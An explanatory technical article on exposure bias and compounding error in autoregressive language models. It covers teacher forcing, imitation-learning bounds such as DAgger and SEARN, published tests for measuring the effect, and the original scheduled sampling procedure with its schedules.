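# Scheduled sampling and related remedies for exposure bias in transformer language models, and their effect on long outputs

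## Teacher forcing, exposure bias and compounding error

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It generates text autoregressively, picking one token, adding it to the text so far, and predicting the next token from the result. Developers train such models on existing text, so during training the model always predicts from correct text, whereas in use it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Researchers have long suspected that this difference makes long outputs go wrong, and they have proposed many ways of training models partly on their own output to prevent this. Scheduled sampling, from 2015, is the best known.

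The sentence "I took a long walk", an example from Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, is enough to show the mechanics. Treat each word as one token. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the sentence into five factors, where the bar means "given":

P(I took a long walk) = P(I) × P(took | I) × P(a | I took) × P(long | I took a) × P(walk | I took a long)

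This is exact, and it holds for any distribution over texts. A good enough next-token predictor can therefore represent any distribution at all, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe as the most tempting defence of the whole approach. Suppose a model gives the five factors the values 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.5. The sentence then has probability 0.00015. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the following loss small over the whole corpus:

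L = −Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here y_t is the gold token, the correct token at position t in the training text. For the five values above, L is about 8.8.

Teacher forcing is training in which the model makes each of these predictions from gold tokens only. Suppose that after "I took" the model gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and the gold word, "a", only 0.3. The loss penalises the low probability of "a", and the fourth prediction still starts from "I took a". Because the whole gold sentence is available in advance, a transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) can compute all five predictions in a single parallel pass. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this advantage with the slowness of sequential methods.

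In free-running generation, no gold sentence supplies the prefix, so the model continues from its own output. If it picks "the" after "I took", the next word has to continue "I took the". The result can still be a good sentence, such as "I took the train", but the model is now working from a prefix that its training text may never have contained. If its next choice is poor, that word also becomes part of the prefix.

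### A mismatch of prefixes and a growth of errors

Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias. The term covers both the difference between the gold prefixes used in training and the model-written prefixes used in generation, and the loss of quality that this difference causes. Compounding error is the growth of the error rate along an output because earlier errors make later ones more likely. The two are often discussed together, which Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) criticize in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*. A model could have exposure bias without compounding error if it did slightly worse on its own prefixes than on gold ones, by the same margin at token 20 as at token 2,000.

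Quality can decline along the output even when errors do not compound. Wu and colleagues split machine translations into a left and a right half and scored each with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. They then supplied gold prefixes at test time, so that earlier mistakes could not affect later words. In English-to-German translation, the left half still scored higher, at 9.43 against 8.36. (Scores for half sentences run low because the reference is the full sentence.) In English-to-Japanese translation, the right half scored higher, whether the model wrote from left to right or from right to left. The researchers attribute this to grammar, since English tends to put more predictable material early in the sentence and Japanese tends to put it late. They also found that errors did propagate. In English-to-Chinese translation, gold prefixes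 raised the score of the half the model wrote first by 1.70 points and that of the half it wrote second by 2.64. Error propagation therefore explained some of the decline, but less than earlier papers had assumed.

Teacher forcing can also fail during training, before the model has to continue from its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task on a star-shaped graph, with several paths leading outward from a central node, in which the model has to write out the path to a given goal. Given the gold path so far, the model can easily predict each later node by looking up the one edge that leaves the current node. The first step out of the centre is hard because it requires looking ahead to the goal. Transformers trained with teacher forcing learned the lookup rule but never learned to choose the first step. These errors occur on gold prefixes, so they are neither exposure bias nor compounding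 error, although the wrong answers may look much the same.

### Two models of length

How much should length matter? The usual pessimistic argument takes a fixed chance e of an error at each token and treats any error as fatal. The share of outputs that survive n tokens is then

(1 − e)^n

If the per-token error rate e is 0.1%, 90.5% of outputs have no errors after 100 tokens, 36.8% after 1,000 and 0.0045% after 10,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan use an error rate of 1%, which gives a more than 86% chance of at least one error within 200 tokens.

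The weak point is the word "fatal". A slip in a proof may well ruin everything after it, whereas a clumsy phrase in a travel article usually does not. A second model allows for this with two states, good and bad. At each token the text passes from good to bad with probability e, and from bad back to good with probability r. If b_t is the chance that token t is bad, then

b_{t+1} = b_t (1 − r) + (1 − b_t) e

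and, starting from a good state,

b_t = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)^t]

The bracketed term approaches 1 as the text gets longer, so the share of bad tokens approaches e/(e + r). For e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, that limit is about 2%. A bad stretch lasts 20 tokens on average, and the share comes within 5% of its limit after about 60 tokens. After that, length makes almost no difference to the quality of the next token. If r is zero, the model reduces to the first one, and the share of bad tokens climbs towards 100%.

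| Output length in tokens | Outputs with no error | Expected bad tokens, no recovery | Expected bad tokens, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 368 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 9,001 | 196 |

The second column applies to both models, because a flawless output never enters the bad state and the ability to recover therefore does not affect its probability. Recovery changes how much damage an error does to the rest of the output. For a task with exactly one acceptable answer and no chance to revise it, such as a long sum, the second column is the right one to read, however well the model writes after an error. For most prose, the last column is closer to what a reader cares about.

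When r is much larger than e, the long-run bad share is roughly e/r, so doubling the rate of recovery lowers it about as much as halving the rate of error. Training a model on its own mistakes is mainly an attempt to raise r. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that an outer program could instead check the output, detect a mistake and backtrack, which allows recovery without retraining the model. A better model may also have both a lower e and a higher r.

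Both models are baselines and don't describe any real system exactly. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 and four contemporary models on repetitive exact tasks. They rejected a constant error rate on all 19 accuracy curves because accuracy fell faster than (1 − e)^n. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy declines more slowly than the formula predicts, because only about 5% to 10% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. Their paper deserves less weight because it synthesizes other people's results and reports no new measurements.

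### What imitation learning contributes

The idea of training a model on its own output came to text generation from structured prediction and imitation learning. In imitation learning, a program (the learner) copies the decisions of an expert, such as a person steering a car. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the expert at work and trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions and prefixes as the situations. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) sets out this equivalence in full and reports near-quadratic growth of error in GPT-2, a small and now very dated model.

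The quadratic bound comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for a task with T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in the situations the expert visits, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². Intuitively, the chance of a wrong step somewhere in the task is roughly εT, and one wrong step can spoil up to T steps after it.

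This is an upper limit, but real examples reach that order of growth. Ross and colleagues quote one by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

This is equivalent to the two-state model above with e and r both equal to ε, so the learner recovers as rarely as it errs. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, whereas a constant error rate would give 0.1. The quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely, because T steps can contain at most T mistakes. Once T exceeds 1/ε, here 1,000 tokens, the bound εT² is greater than T and is therefore uninformative.

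Training the learner on the situations it gets itself into gives a better limit. Suppose its error rate in those situations is ε, and a single wrong step adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the excess cost is at most uεT. The proof works by handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Each of the T handovers adds at most u times the chance of a wrong step. If u is a small constant, the excess cost is on the order of εT rather than εT².

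The linear limit depends on u staying small, and Ross and colleagues name two cases in which it does. In one, the cost merely counts disagreements with the expert. In the other, the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. Where one wrong step ruins the rest, u grows to the order of T and the limit is again εT². The limit depends on recovery, as it did in the two-state model, but here the condition concerns the expert's ability to recover, which the learner must still acquire. The two ε are also different quantities. A learner may find the situations its own mistakes lead to much harder than the expert's, and the linear limit is useful only if it can learn to act well in them.

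DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, obtains the necessary data in rounds:

1. Record the expert and train a first learner on the recordings.
2. Run the learner and note every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on everything, and go back to the second step.

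In the early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't reach situations that will not matter later. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and its ε is the error of the best available learner on the data gathered over those rounds. The researchers tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, on Super Mario Bros. and on a character-recognition benchmark. All three had an expert available on demand, whether a person, a planning program or the known labels. No such expert exists for free text, where it would have to supply the right next word after any prefix a model might produce.

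*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) had earlier described SEARN, which gets its training signal more laboriously. SEARN begins with a policy that reads the right answers off the training labels. In each round, the current policy produces a complete output for every training example. At every position in that output, SEARN tries each possible action, lets the current policy finish the sequence, and records how much worse the result is than the best alternative. It then trains a classifier on these differences and combines it with the old policy, so that the new classifier makes each decision with probability β and the old policy makes it otherwise. The rounds continue until the original label-reading policy makes few of the decisions, and SEARN then removes it.

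SEARN would be hard to run on a language model as it stands. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, every position would need 10,000 completed sentences. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) gives the guarantee as holding within 2T³ ln T rounds, which is about 184,000 for a 30-word sentence. SEARN also produces a random mixture of classifiers, whereas DAgger produces a single policy. Later methods kept SEARN's basic idea of letting the model act during training and teaching it from the states it reaches.

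### When the quadratic cost does not arise

For years the gap between εT² and εT was the standard theoretical reason to distrust teacher forcing. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of the gap came from the older analysis, which counted wrong actions. Language models minimise the logarithmic loss given earlier, and for that loss the result is different. Take n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, a finite set of |Π| candidate policies that includes the expert, and total rewards between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall against the expert is at most

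8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The bound does not contain T, so it does not grow with output length when the reward is a single score for the whole output. When every step earns its own reward, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with length. Both results assume that the policies share parameters across positions, as transformers do. Otherwise |Π|, the number of candidate policies, also grows rapidly with length.

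By the chain rule, the summed log loss over tokens is the log loss of the entire sequence, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole outputs, not just of single steps. When the expert is deterministic, the learner and expert produce the same tokens until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whether the learner continues from its own prefixes or the expert's.

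Text is not deterministic, however, since many good continuations can follow "I took". Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert chooses at random and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with T². It falls back to the order of T if the expert can recover from any single action, meaning that no one action changes the expected future reward by more than a constant. These lower bounds also apply to learners that can query the expert during training, as DAgger does. Interaction brings no general advantage as long as the candidate policies include the expert and share parameters, though Foster and colleagues construct specific problems in which it helps a great deal.

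In their experiments, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow in a language-like task, where a transformer had to close open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer strings needing a more complex model.

The remaining condition, that the set of candidate models contains the true source of the text, is the least likely to hold for language. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when it fails. The paper compares the trained model with the best model in its class, measuring each one's squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) from the true distribution over whole sequences. In bad cases, the trained model's distance is larger by a factor that grows at least in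 proportion to length. No objective that sums a loss over tokens can avoid this growth, and the paper explicitly includes the objectives of interactive imitation learning. A method that avoids it exists in principle but is computationally impractical. Errors can therefore amplify with length under teacher forcing, but the theory does not guarantee that training on the model's own prefixes would prevent this.

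Discrete tokens at least avoid the worst case known for continuous actions such as motor commands, where the error of a learner trained by regression can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) recounts this exponential growth and proves that error grows only linearly in a narrower case, where the system damps small deviations and the learner's distribution over actions changes gradually between similar situations.

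### From sentences to thousands of tokens

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neural text generation. At each position during training, the model's own prediction replaces the gold input token with probability p, which rises as training proceeds. The target remains the next gold token, so no expert has to judge what the model has written.

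The claim that such training protects long outputs dates from a time when outputs were short. Ranzato and colleagues put a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, and in translation papers "long" meant 50 to 100 tokens. Duckworth and colleagues used longer maximum lengths, 500 and 1,500, in summarisation. Today "long" means thousands of tokens, and Arbuzov and colleagues note that current models stay coherent over that length. This change affects how to read the older evidence, because the predicted benefit of recovery is small in short outputs. With the error rates used above, the model without recovery predicts 1.3 bad tokens in a 50-token sentence and the model with recovery predicts 0.6, a difference that a translation score could easily miss. At 10,000 tokens the predictions are 9,001 and 196.

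## How to measure exposure bias in a trained model

Training a model on its own output takes extra time and can make the model worse, so it makes sense to check first whether the model has exposure bias. Perplexity, the usual score for a language model, can't show whether it does. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which evaluators normally compute using gold prefixes only, so a model with excellent perplexity may still continue its own text badly.

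Three kinds of test are useful for measuring exposure bias. The first compares the model's accuracy at each position when the prefix is reference text with its accuracy when the model wrote the prefix. The second swaps the prefix and compares the continuations. The third compares the free-running loss with the loss expected if errors did not accumulate. Published results range from a loss of about 1% to a doubling of the error rate, and much of the disagreement arises because the tests count different things as errors.

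### Accuracy by position

The simplest test uses held-out texts with known answers, such as sentences with reference translations. The evaluator runs the model on each text twice, once on gold prefixes and once free-running, and plots the accuracy of both runs at every position. A free-running curve below the gold one is a sign of exposure bias. If the gap widens along the output, errors may be compounding.

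The free-running curve alone cannot establish exposure bias, because its fall may come from the position confound. Wu and colleagues found from half-sentence scores that some parts of a sentence are harder to predict even on gold prefixes. As a further check, they trained models that write every sentence backwards. If propagated errors caused the decline, a backward model should do better on the right half of the sentence, which it writes first. In German-to-English translation it did worse there, scoring 7.83 BLEU against 9.41 for the left half. A backward summariser of English news sentences showed the same pattern.

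Word statistics support their grammatical explanation. In the English training sentences, the average probability of a word given the two words before it was 0.181 in left halves and 0.116 in right halves. In Japanese, it was 0.171 in left halves and 0.191 in right halves.

The confound can also hide compounding errors. In English-to-Turkish translation, the free-running model did better on the left half of sentences, but when given gold prefixes it did better on the right half (7.96 against 7.44 on the left). Turkish sentences apparently get easier toward the end, and propagated errors more than cancelled that advantage.

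Comparing the two runs at the same position avoids the confound, because the linguistic difficulty is the same. The table shows how many BLEU points gold prefixes added to each half of the sentence in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

| Translation into | Writing direction | Gain in half written first | Gain in half written second |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | left to right | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| English | right to left | 0.62 | 1.00 |
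| German | left to right | 1.53 | 1.76 |
| German | right to left | 1.92 | 3.60 |
| Chinese | left to right | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| Chinese | right to left | 1.77 | 2.82 |
| Japanese | left to right | 2.01 | 2.82 |
| Japanese | right to left | 1.35 | 1.50 |

Gold prefixes helped the half written second more in all eight comparisons, which is consistent with errors building up along the sentence. How much of the decline this explains varies a lot by language. In left-to-right models, gold prefixes removed about 18% of the left half's lead in English and German, but 63% in Chinese.

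Even these gains are probably too large to be a fair measure of exposure bias. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) warns against using a single reference in this way. In one of its examples, the model translates a German sentence as "We can't just do that", while the reference has "It is impossible for us to do that". The model's version is fine but scores badly. Given the gold words "It is", the model can guess much more of the reference. Part of the gap therefore measures agreement with one wording, and this part probably grows with position, because two valid wordings tend to differ more as they continue.

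The same objection applies to a steeper curve in Liu, Meng and colleagues' *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They sampled 100,000 English–German sentence pairs and averaged the model's precision over 1,000 tokens at each position. The gap between gold and free-running precision widened rapidly along the sentence, and they later based a replacement schedule on this result.

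For gold prefixes, Liu and colleagues counted a predicted word as correct only if it equalled the gold word at the same position. For free-running output, they accepted a match within a window of three positions, after cutting or padding each translation to the length of the reference. This window is still too narrow. In the example above, "do" and "that" come three places earlier in the model's translation than in the reference, so if the window covers one place on either side, a correct translation gets a precision of zero. They saw similar curves when they matched longer strings of words, but those matches still depend on a single wording. They also drew their sentences from the training data, which the model may partly remember, and this would raise precision on gold prefixes. The curve is good evidence that a gap exists, but it doesn't reliably show how fast errors compound.

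In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) found a very large gap on speech. They trained a small model to remove noise from recordings, with short snippets of sound coded as tokens, then transcribed the cleaned-up speech automatically and counted the words that differed from a transcript of the clean original. With EnCodec, one of the sound codes they tried, the word error rate was 18.29% on gold prefixes and 37.50% free-running. A model that predicted every token without looking at its earlier output had an error rate of 30.21%, so exposure bias outweighed the benefit of writing token by token. When they switched teacher forcing off for the last five passes over the training data, the free-running error fell to 23.97%.

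Speech may be so much worse because EnCodec describes each moment of sound with several tokens, four in this experiment, and the model predicts them all at once. If each token had, say, a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong 18.5% of the time. This explanation fits the result for a code with a single token per moment, which keeps mostly the linguistic content and had a much smaller gap, 20.81% against 27.73%. Not all of the difference is exposure bias, because gold tokens from the clean recording also reveal part of the answer, as they do in translation. The repair is also a little hard to judge because Della Libera and colleagues report no control model with five further passes of teacher forcing.

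Very short outputs leave little room for exposure bias. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) tested two chess-playing language models on about 12,800 positions, where each answer is a single move of a few tokens. A Llama model chose the best move about 3% less often when running free than on gold prefixes, and a smaller Pythia model less than 1% less often. Both produced legal moves more often when running free. Junkin and Nathanson suggest that the models had learned the rules of chess notation. A simpler explanation may be that, on gold prefixes, the model predicts each token from the gold tokens before it rather than from its own earlier guesses, so a guess at one piece can end up next to a guess at another piece's destination. The gold run is a useful baseline for accuracy at each token, but its combined guesses are not an output that the model would write.

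### Swapping the prefix

Open-ended text avoids the dependence on a single reference, because no particular continuation is the right one. He and colleagues used it for a prefix-swapping test that is easy to copy:

1. Take the first 20 tokens of a real article as a prompt.
2. Add a prefix of fixed length, either from the article itself or written by the model.
3. Let the model write 20 more tokens, and score only those.
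4. Repeat with longer prefixes and with deliberately corrupted ones.

Two ratios, EB-M and EB-C, can be used to measure exposure bias. EB-M divides the score of continuations after gold prefixes by their score after model-written prefixes. If the score is BLEU against 10,000 real passages, it measures how closely the continuations resemble real text in general, but not whether they fit the prefix. EB-C measures that fit, but only for the next token. It divides the distance between the model's next-token distribution and the true one after model-written prefixes by the same distance after gold prefixes. A value above 1 for either ratio is a sign of exposure bias.

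He et al. illustrate EB-C with a toy example. Suppose texts consist of two letters, each A or B with equal probability. A badly made model starts with A 90% of the time. After A, it writes A again 90% of the time, which is 0.4 away from the correct 50%. After B, it writes each letter with the correct probability. Real texts start with A half the time, so the average distance on gold prefixes is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The model's own texts start with A 90% of the time, so the average distance on its own prefixes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. EB-C is the ratio of the two, 0.36/0.2 = 1.8. It is above 1 because the model's predictions are worst after the opening it generates most often. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this pattern, since a model normally learns most about the openings that are common in its data.

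The EB-M experiment used a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. EB-C requires the true distribution, which is unknown for real text, so the experiment used a trained 16-layer transformer as the true distribution and trained a 4-layer transformer on text sampled from it. The last two rows of the table use gold prefixes with the words shuffled instead of model-written prefixes.

| Measure | 20-token prefix | 60-token prefix | 100-token prefix |
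|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon distance | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| EB-M, BLEU, shuffled prefix | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon distance, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. The earlier version by He, Zhang and colleagues, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-Ended Language Generation* (2019), has the same results for model-written prefixes but different ones for shuffled text, with an EB-M of 1.106 and an EB-C of 1.553 at 20 tokens.

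EB-M is not a sensitive measure. A hundred words of scrambled text lower the score by only about a tenth, so the other rows need to be compared with the shuffled ones. By that comparison, the model's own prefixes did at most about 3% of the damage that scrambled ones did. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, gave nearly the same result, with BLEU ratios between 1.002 and 1.005. He et al. conclude that the distortion is small and does not grow along the text. This seems fair up to 100 tokens, although the ratio for backward BLEU, which measures how varied the generated text is, rises from 1.002 to 1.010. The rise is tiny, but it leaves open the possibility of a slow loss of variety over thousands of tokens.

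Human raters gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations at 3.61 after 60 gold tokens and 3.59 after 60 model-written ones. They rated consistency with the preceding text at 3.93 and 3.80, respectively. The quality gap of 0.02 had an uncertainty of 0.08, so this evaluation could rule out a large effect but could not have detected one of 1%.

He and colleagues think the model keeps errors from building up by repairing its text as it writes, which they call self-recovery. To test this, they corrupted a prefix, let the model write a stretch of text, and scored only what came after that stretch. The longer the stretch, the closer the score came to normal. This test is about as direct a way as there is to observe the recovery rate r in the two-state model. They saw the same thing in a few translations. When they forced the model to open a sentence about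 going to court with "ge bor last", it continued "year , i went to court".

A model may recover fluency more easily than meaning. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English transformer on medical text and tested it on law, IT, the Koran and subtitles. Given the German for "We found him", the model wrote "Do not pass it." German-speaking annotators classed 33% of these out-of-domain translations as hallucinations, meaning at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1% of the translations of medical text.

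Their diagnostic takes little compute because the model does not have to generate anything. It feeds the model the reference translation and records the probability of each word, then does the same with a distractor, a random medical sentence of the same length. On out-of-domain sources, the reference was clearly more probable than the distractor only over the first few words. After that the two were about equally probable, so once the model had started on the wrong sentence, the later probabilities would do little to return it to the right one. On medical text, the first words of the reference were far more probable than the distractor's, which made a wrong start unlikely.

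Wang and Sennrich then fine-tuned the model with minimum risk training. This method samples several translations from the model (four in this experiment) and shifts probability towards those with higher BLEU, so the model learns from its own prefixes. Out-of-domain hallucinations fell from 33% to 26% and BLEU rose from 11.2 to 12.0, while BLEU on medical text stayed at about 59. The advantage of the reference over the distractor also widened at later positions. A link with exposure bias is plausible, but minimum risk training changes the objective as well as the prefixes, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

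All prefix-swap tests should report the absolute scores next to the ratio. A model that ignores the prefix and picks words at random according to their frequency has no exposure bias, but it writes nonsense. He et al. also tested ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing. Its EB-C was mostly below 1, so it did better on its own prefixes than on gold ones, yet its developers acknowledged that it wrote worse text than a teacher-forced model.

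### Free-running loss against a no-accumulation baseline

The remaining test asks how much extra loss a model collects over a whole output. Arora and colleagues derived it from the imitation-learning bounds. It needs a stand-in for the true source of the text, usually a better model, so that one can calculate how far the tested model is from the right distribution after any prefix. The procedure is:

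1. On gold prefixes, measure the average error per token up to length l, and call it ε. The error at each position is the expected value of log(o/p), where o is the stand-in's probability for the next token and p is the tested model's.
2. Let the model write freely, and add up the same quantity over its own prefixes. Call the total R.
3. Calculate the excess error as (R − lε)/(lε).

If errors don't accumulate, R equals lε and the excess is zero. The baseline is measured on gold text at the same positions, which removes most of the confounding effect of position.

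Arora and colleagues applied this to the smallest GPT-2, using a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the stand-in. They used 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and capped the texts at 512 tokens. The results depended heavily on the decoding rule, which picks each token from the model's probabilities.

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repetition of four-token strings |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the 5 best partial texts) | 69.7% | 0.81 |
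| Greedy (always the most probable token) | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the smallest set of tokens with 94% of the probability | 48.7% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35.4% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 (flattens the probabilities) | 24.8% | 0.16 |
| Human text | n/a | 0.03 |

(The caption of one of their graphs puts the greedy figure at over 70%, which doesn't match their own table.)

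The near-quadratic growth that they report is a statement about the shape of the curve, and the size is much less dramatic. Suppose the excess grows in proportion to length and reaches 61% at 512 tokens. The total error up to token l is then

lε × (1 + 0.61 × l/512)

and the error at token l alone is

ε × (1 + 1.22 × l/512)

At the end of the 512-token text, the model's per-token error is about 2.2 times what it would be on gold prefixes, and its total error is 1.6 times the no-accumulation baseline. The effect is noticeable at this length but far below the quadratic worst-case bound, which would have allowed a total error 512 times the baseline.

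The test also confirmed that perplexity is a weak guide to free-running error. As the measured length varied, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on gold prefixes, but only 0.40 with the free-running error per token.

### Why the results disagree

He and colleagues found almost no exposure bias in small models tested on Wikipedia articles, while Arora and colleagues found a large effect in a similar test. The decoding rule explains part of this difference. He and colleagues mainly used plain sampling, whereas Arora and colleagues' most striking figures come from greedy and beam search, which made GPT-2 repeat itself in loops. Arora and colleagues correctly point out that the decoding rule doesn't change the error on gold prefixes, so the differences in their table must come from the prefixes the model wrote. But teacher forcing isn't the only reason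 those prefixes are unusual. Even a perfect language model would write unusual text if it always picked the most probable word. Switching from greedy decoding to plain sampling cut the excess error by about a third without any retraining.

Length explains some of the remaining difference between the results, but not all of it. If the excess error under plain sampling also grew steadily, the error at token 100 would be about 15% above the gold level, while He and colleagues found 1% to 3% at most. The two groups also measure distance differently. Jensen–Shannon distance has an upper limit but log(o/p) does not, so a few tokens to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate the average of log(o/p). Training differed too. The 4-layer model in the EB-C test was trained on text sampled from the stand-in for the true distribution, while GPT-2 was not, and imitation learning theory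 gives weaker guarantees when the model class does not contain the true source. Neither paper reports both measures on the same model, so it's hard to tell how much each difference contributes.

The task probably matters most. In open-ended text, a continuation counts as good if it reads well. A translation or a cleaned-up recording has to preserve particular content, and there a fluent mistake is still a mistake. The speech experiment shows this within a single set of outputs. The automatic rating of sound quality barely moved between gold and self-written prefixes, from 3.17 to 3.15, while the word error rate doubled. Judged by sound quality alone, that model would have looked as healthy as He and colleagues' transformer. Anyone running these tests should therefore score what the application needs, at the length and with the decoding rule it will use. (Tests of current large models on long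 exact tasks are a separate body of evidence.)

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, recommends text generation without a source as the proper test of exposure bias, because a translation model can rely on the source sentence as well as its own earlier words. Wang and Sennrich's results suggest that this support fails on unfamiliar text, where their model relied on its own earlier words even though the source had guided it well on familiar medical text.

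Schmidt also doubts that exposure bias is a separate problem. A model with enough capacity can match its training data under teacher forcing, so what people call exposure bias would be a failure to generalise to new sequences, judged by a measure other than likelihood, which they rarely specify. On this view, if the remedies work, they work as regularisation, by making the training task noisier so that the model memorises less.

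Schmidt's experiments fit that view. With a small recurrent network and a million sentences from books, ordinary training reached a loss per sentence of 47.65 on the training set and 53.01 on the test set. Scheduled sampling with a replacement probability of 1% raised the training loss to 48.08 and lowered the test loss to 52.90. In a variant with an added random component, 1% replacement also helped slightly, but 10% gave a worse test loss than no replacement. These losses were measured on gold prefixes, so the improvement can't be due to better handling of the model's own mistakes.

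A useful first step is to compare the loss on training text with the loss on new text, using gold prefixes for both. If the loss on new text is much higher, more data or ordinary regularisation is the obvious remedy to try. If the two losses are close and the free-running results are still poor, there is a better case for training on the model's own output. In either case, a lower test loss is not evidence that a remedy reduced exposure bias. Only running the same prefix test before and after training can provide that evidence.

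## The original scheduled sampling procedure

Bengio and colleagues designed scheduled sampling for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary of it in a vector called the state. Under teacher forcing, the network updates its state with the gold token at every position. Scheduled sampling changes only that input. For one training example, such as an image with its caption, Bengio and colleagues proceed as follows:

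1. Compute a starting state from the image.
2. Use the state to compute a probability for every possible next token, and add −log of the gold token's probability to the loss.
3. Draw a token from those probabilities, or take the most probable one.
4. Flip a coin. With probability p, the next input is the model's token, and otherwise it is the gold token.
5. Update the state with that input and return to step 2, until the gold sequence ends.
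6. Adjust the parameters to lower the total loss.

In the earlier example, "I took a long walk", the network gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and the gold word "a" 0.3 after "I took". The loss at this position is −log 0.3, or about 1.2, whether or not the coin flip replaces "a" in the next input. If it does and the network draws "the", the state now summarises "I took the", and the next target is still "long". "Long" fits after "the", but the gold word often fits badly after a replacement, and critics have called the objective inconsistent for this reason.

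The input changes less often than tokens are replaced, because the network sometimes draws the gold token anyway. In the example, it draws the gold token "a" 30% of the time, so with p = 0.5 the input changes only 35% of the time.

In the notation of Duckworth and colleagues, where ỹ is the token that the network actually received and X is the image or other source, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | ỹ_1, …, ỹ_{t−1}, X)

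A recurrent network processes the sequence in order even under teacher forcing, so it has already computed the probabilities needed to sample the next input. Bengio and colleagues found that training with scheduled sampling took about as long as training without it. A transformer normally processes all positions at once, so these probabilities are not yet available when its inputs are chosen.

No gradient flows through the choice of token. Training usually traces the loss back through every calculation that contributed to it, but drawing a word is a discrete step. A tiny change in the parameters nearly always gives the same word and occasionally a quite different one. Bengio and colleagues therefore treated the drawn word as a fixed input and left the missing gradient to future work. If "the" leads to a bad prediction three words later, the network learns to predict better after "the", but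 it does not learn from that error to avoid "the". In the two-state model, scheduled sampling therefore trains the recovery rate r, while the error rate e gets only the usual training signal.

### Three schedules

An untrained network draws more or less random words, so replacing many gold tokens at the start gives it little to learn from. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Bengio and colleagues reported that training which starts with few gold tokens "often never converges". Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, attribute the difficulty to extremely noisy gradients early in training. The remedy is to let p rise with the training step i. Bengio and colleagues define their schedules by the probability of keeping the gold token. Converted to replacement probabilities, they are:

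- Linear: p_i = 1 − max(ε, k − c·i)
- Exponential: p_i = 1 − k^i, with k below 1
- Inverse sigmoid: p_i = 1 − k/(k + exp(i/k)), with k at least 1

In the linear schedule, ε is the smallest share of gold tokens the network receives, k sets the starting point, and c sets the slope. The letter k means something different in each formula.

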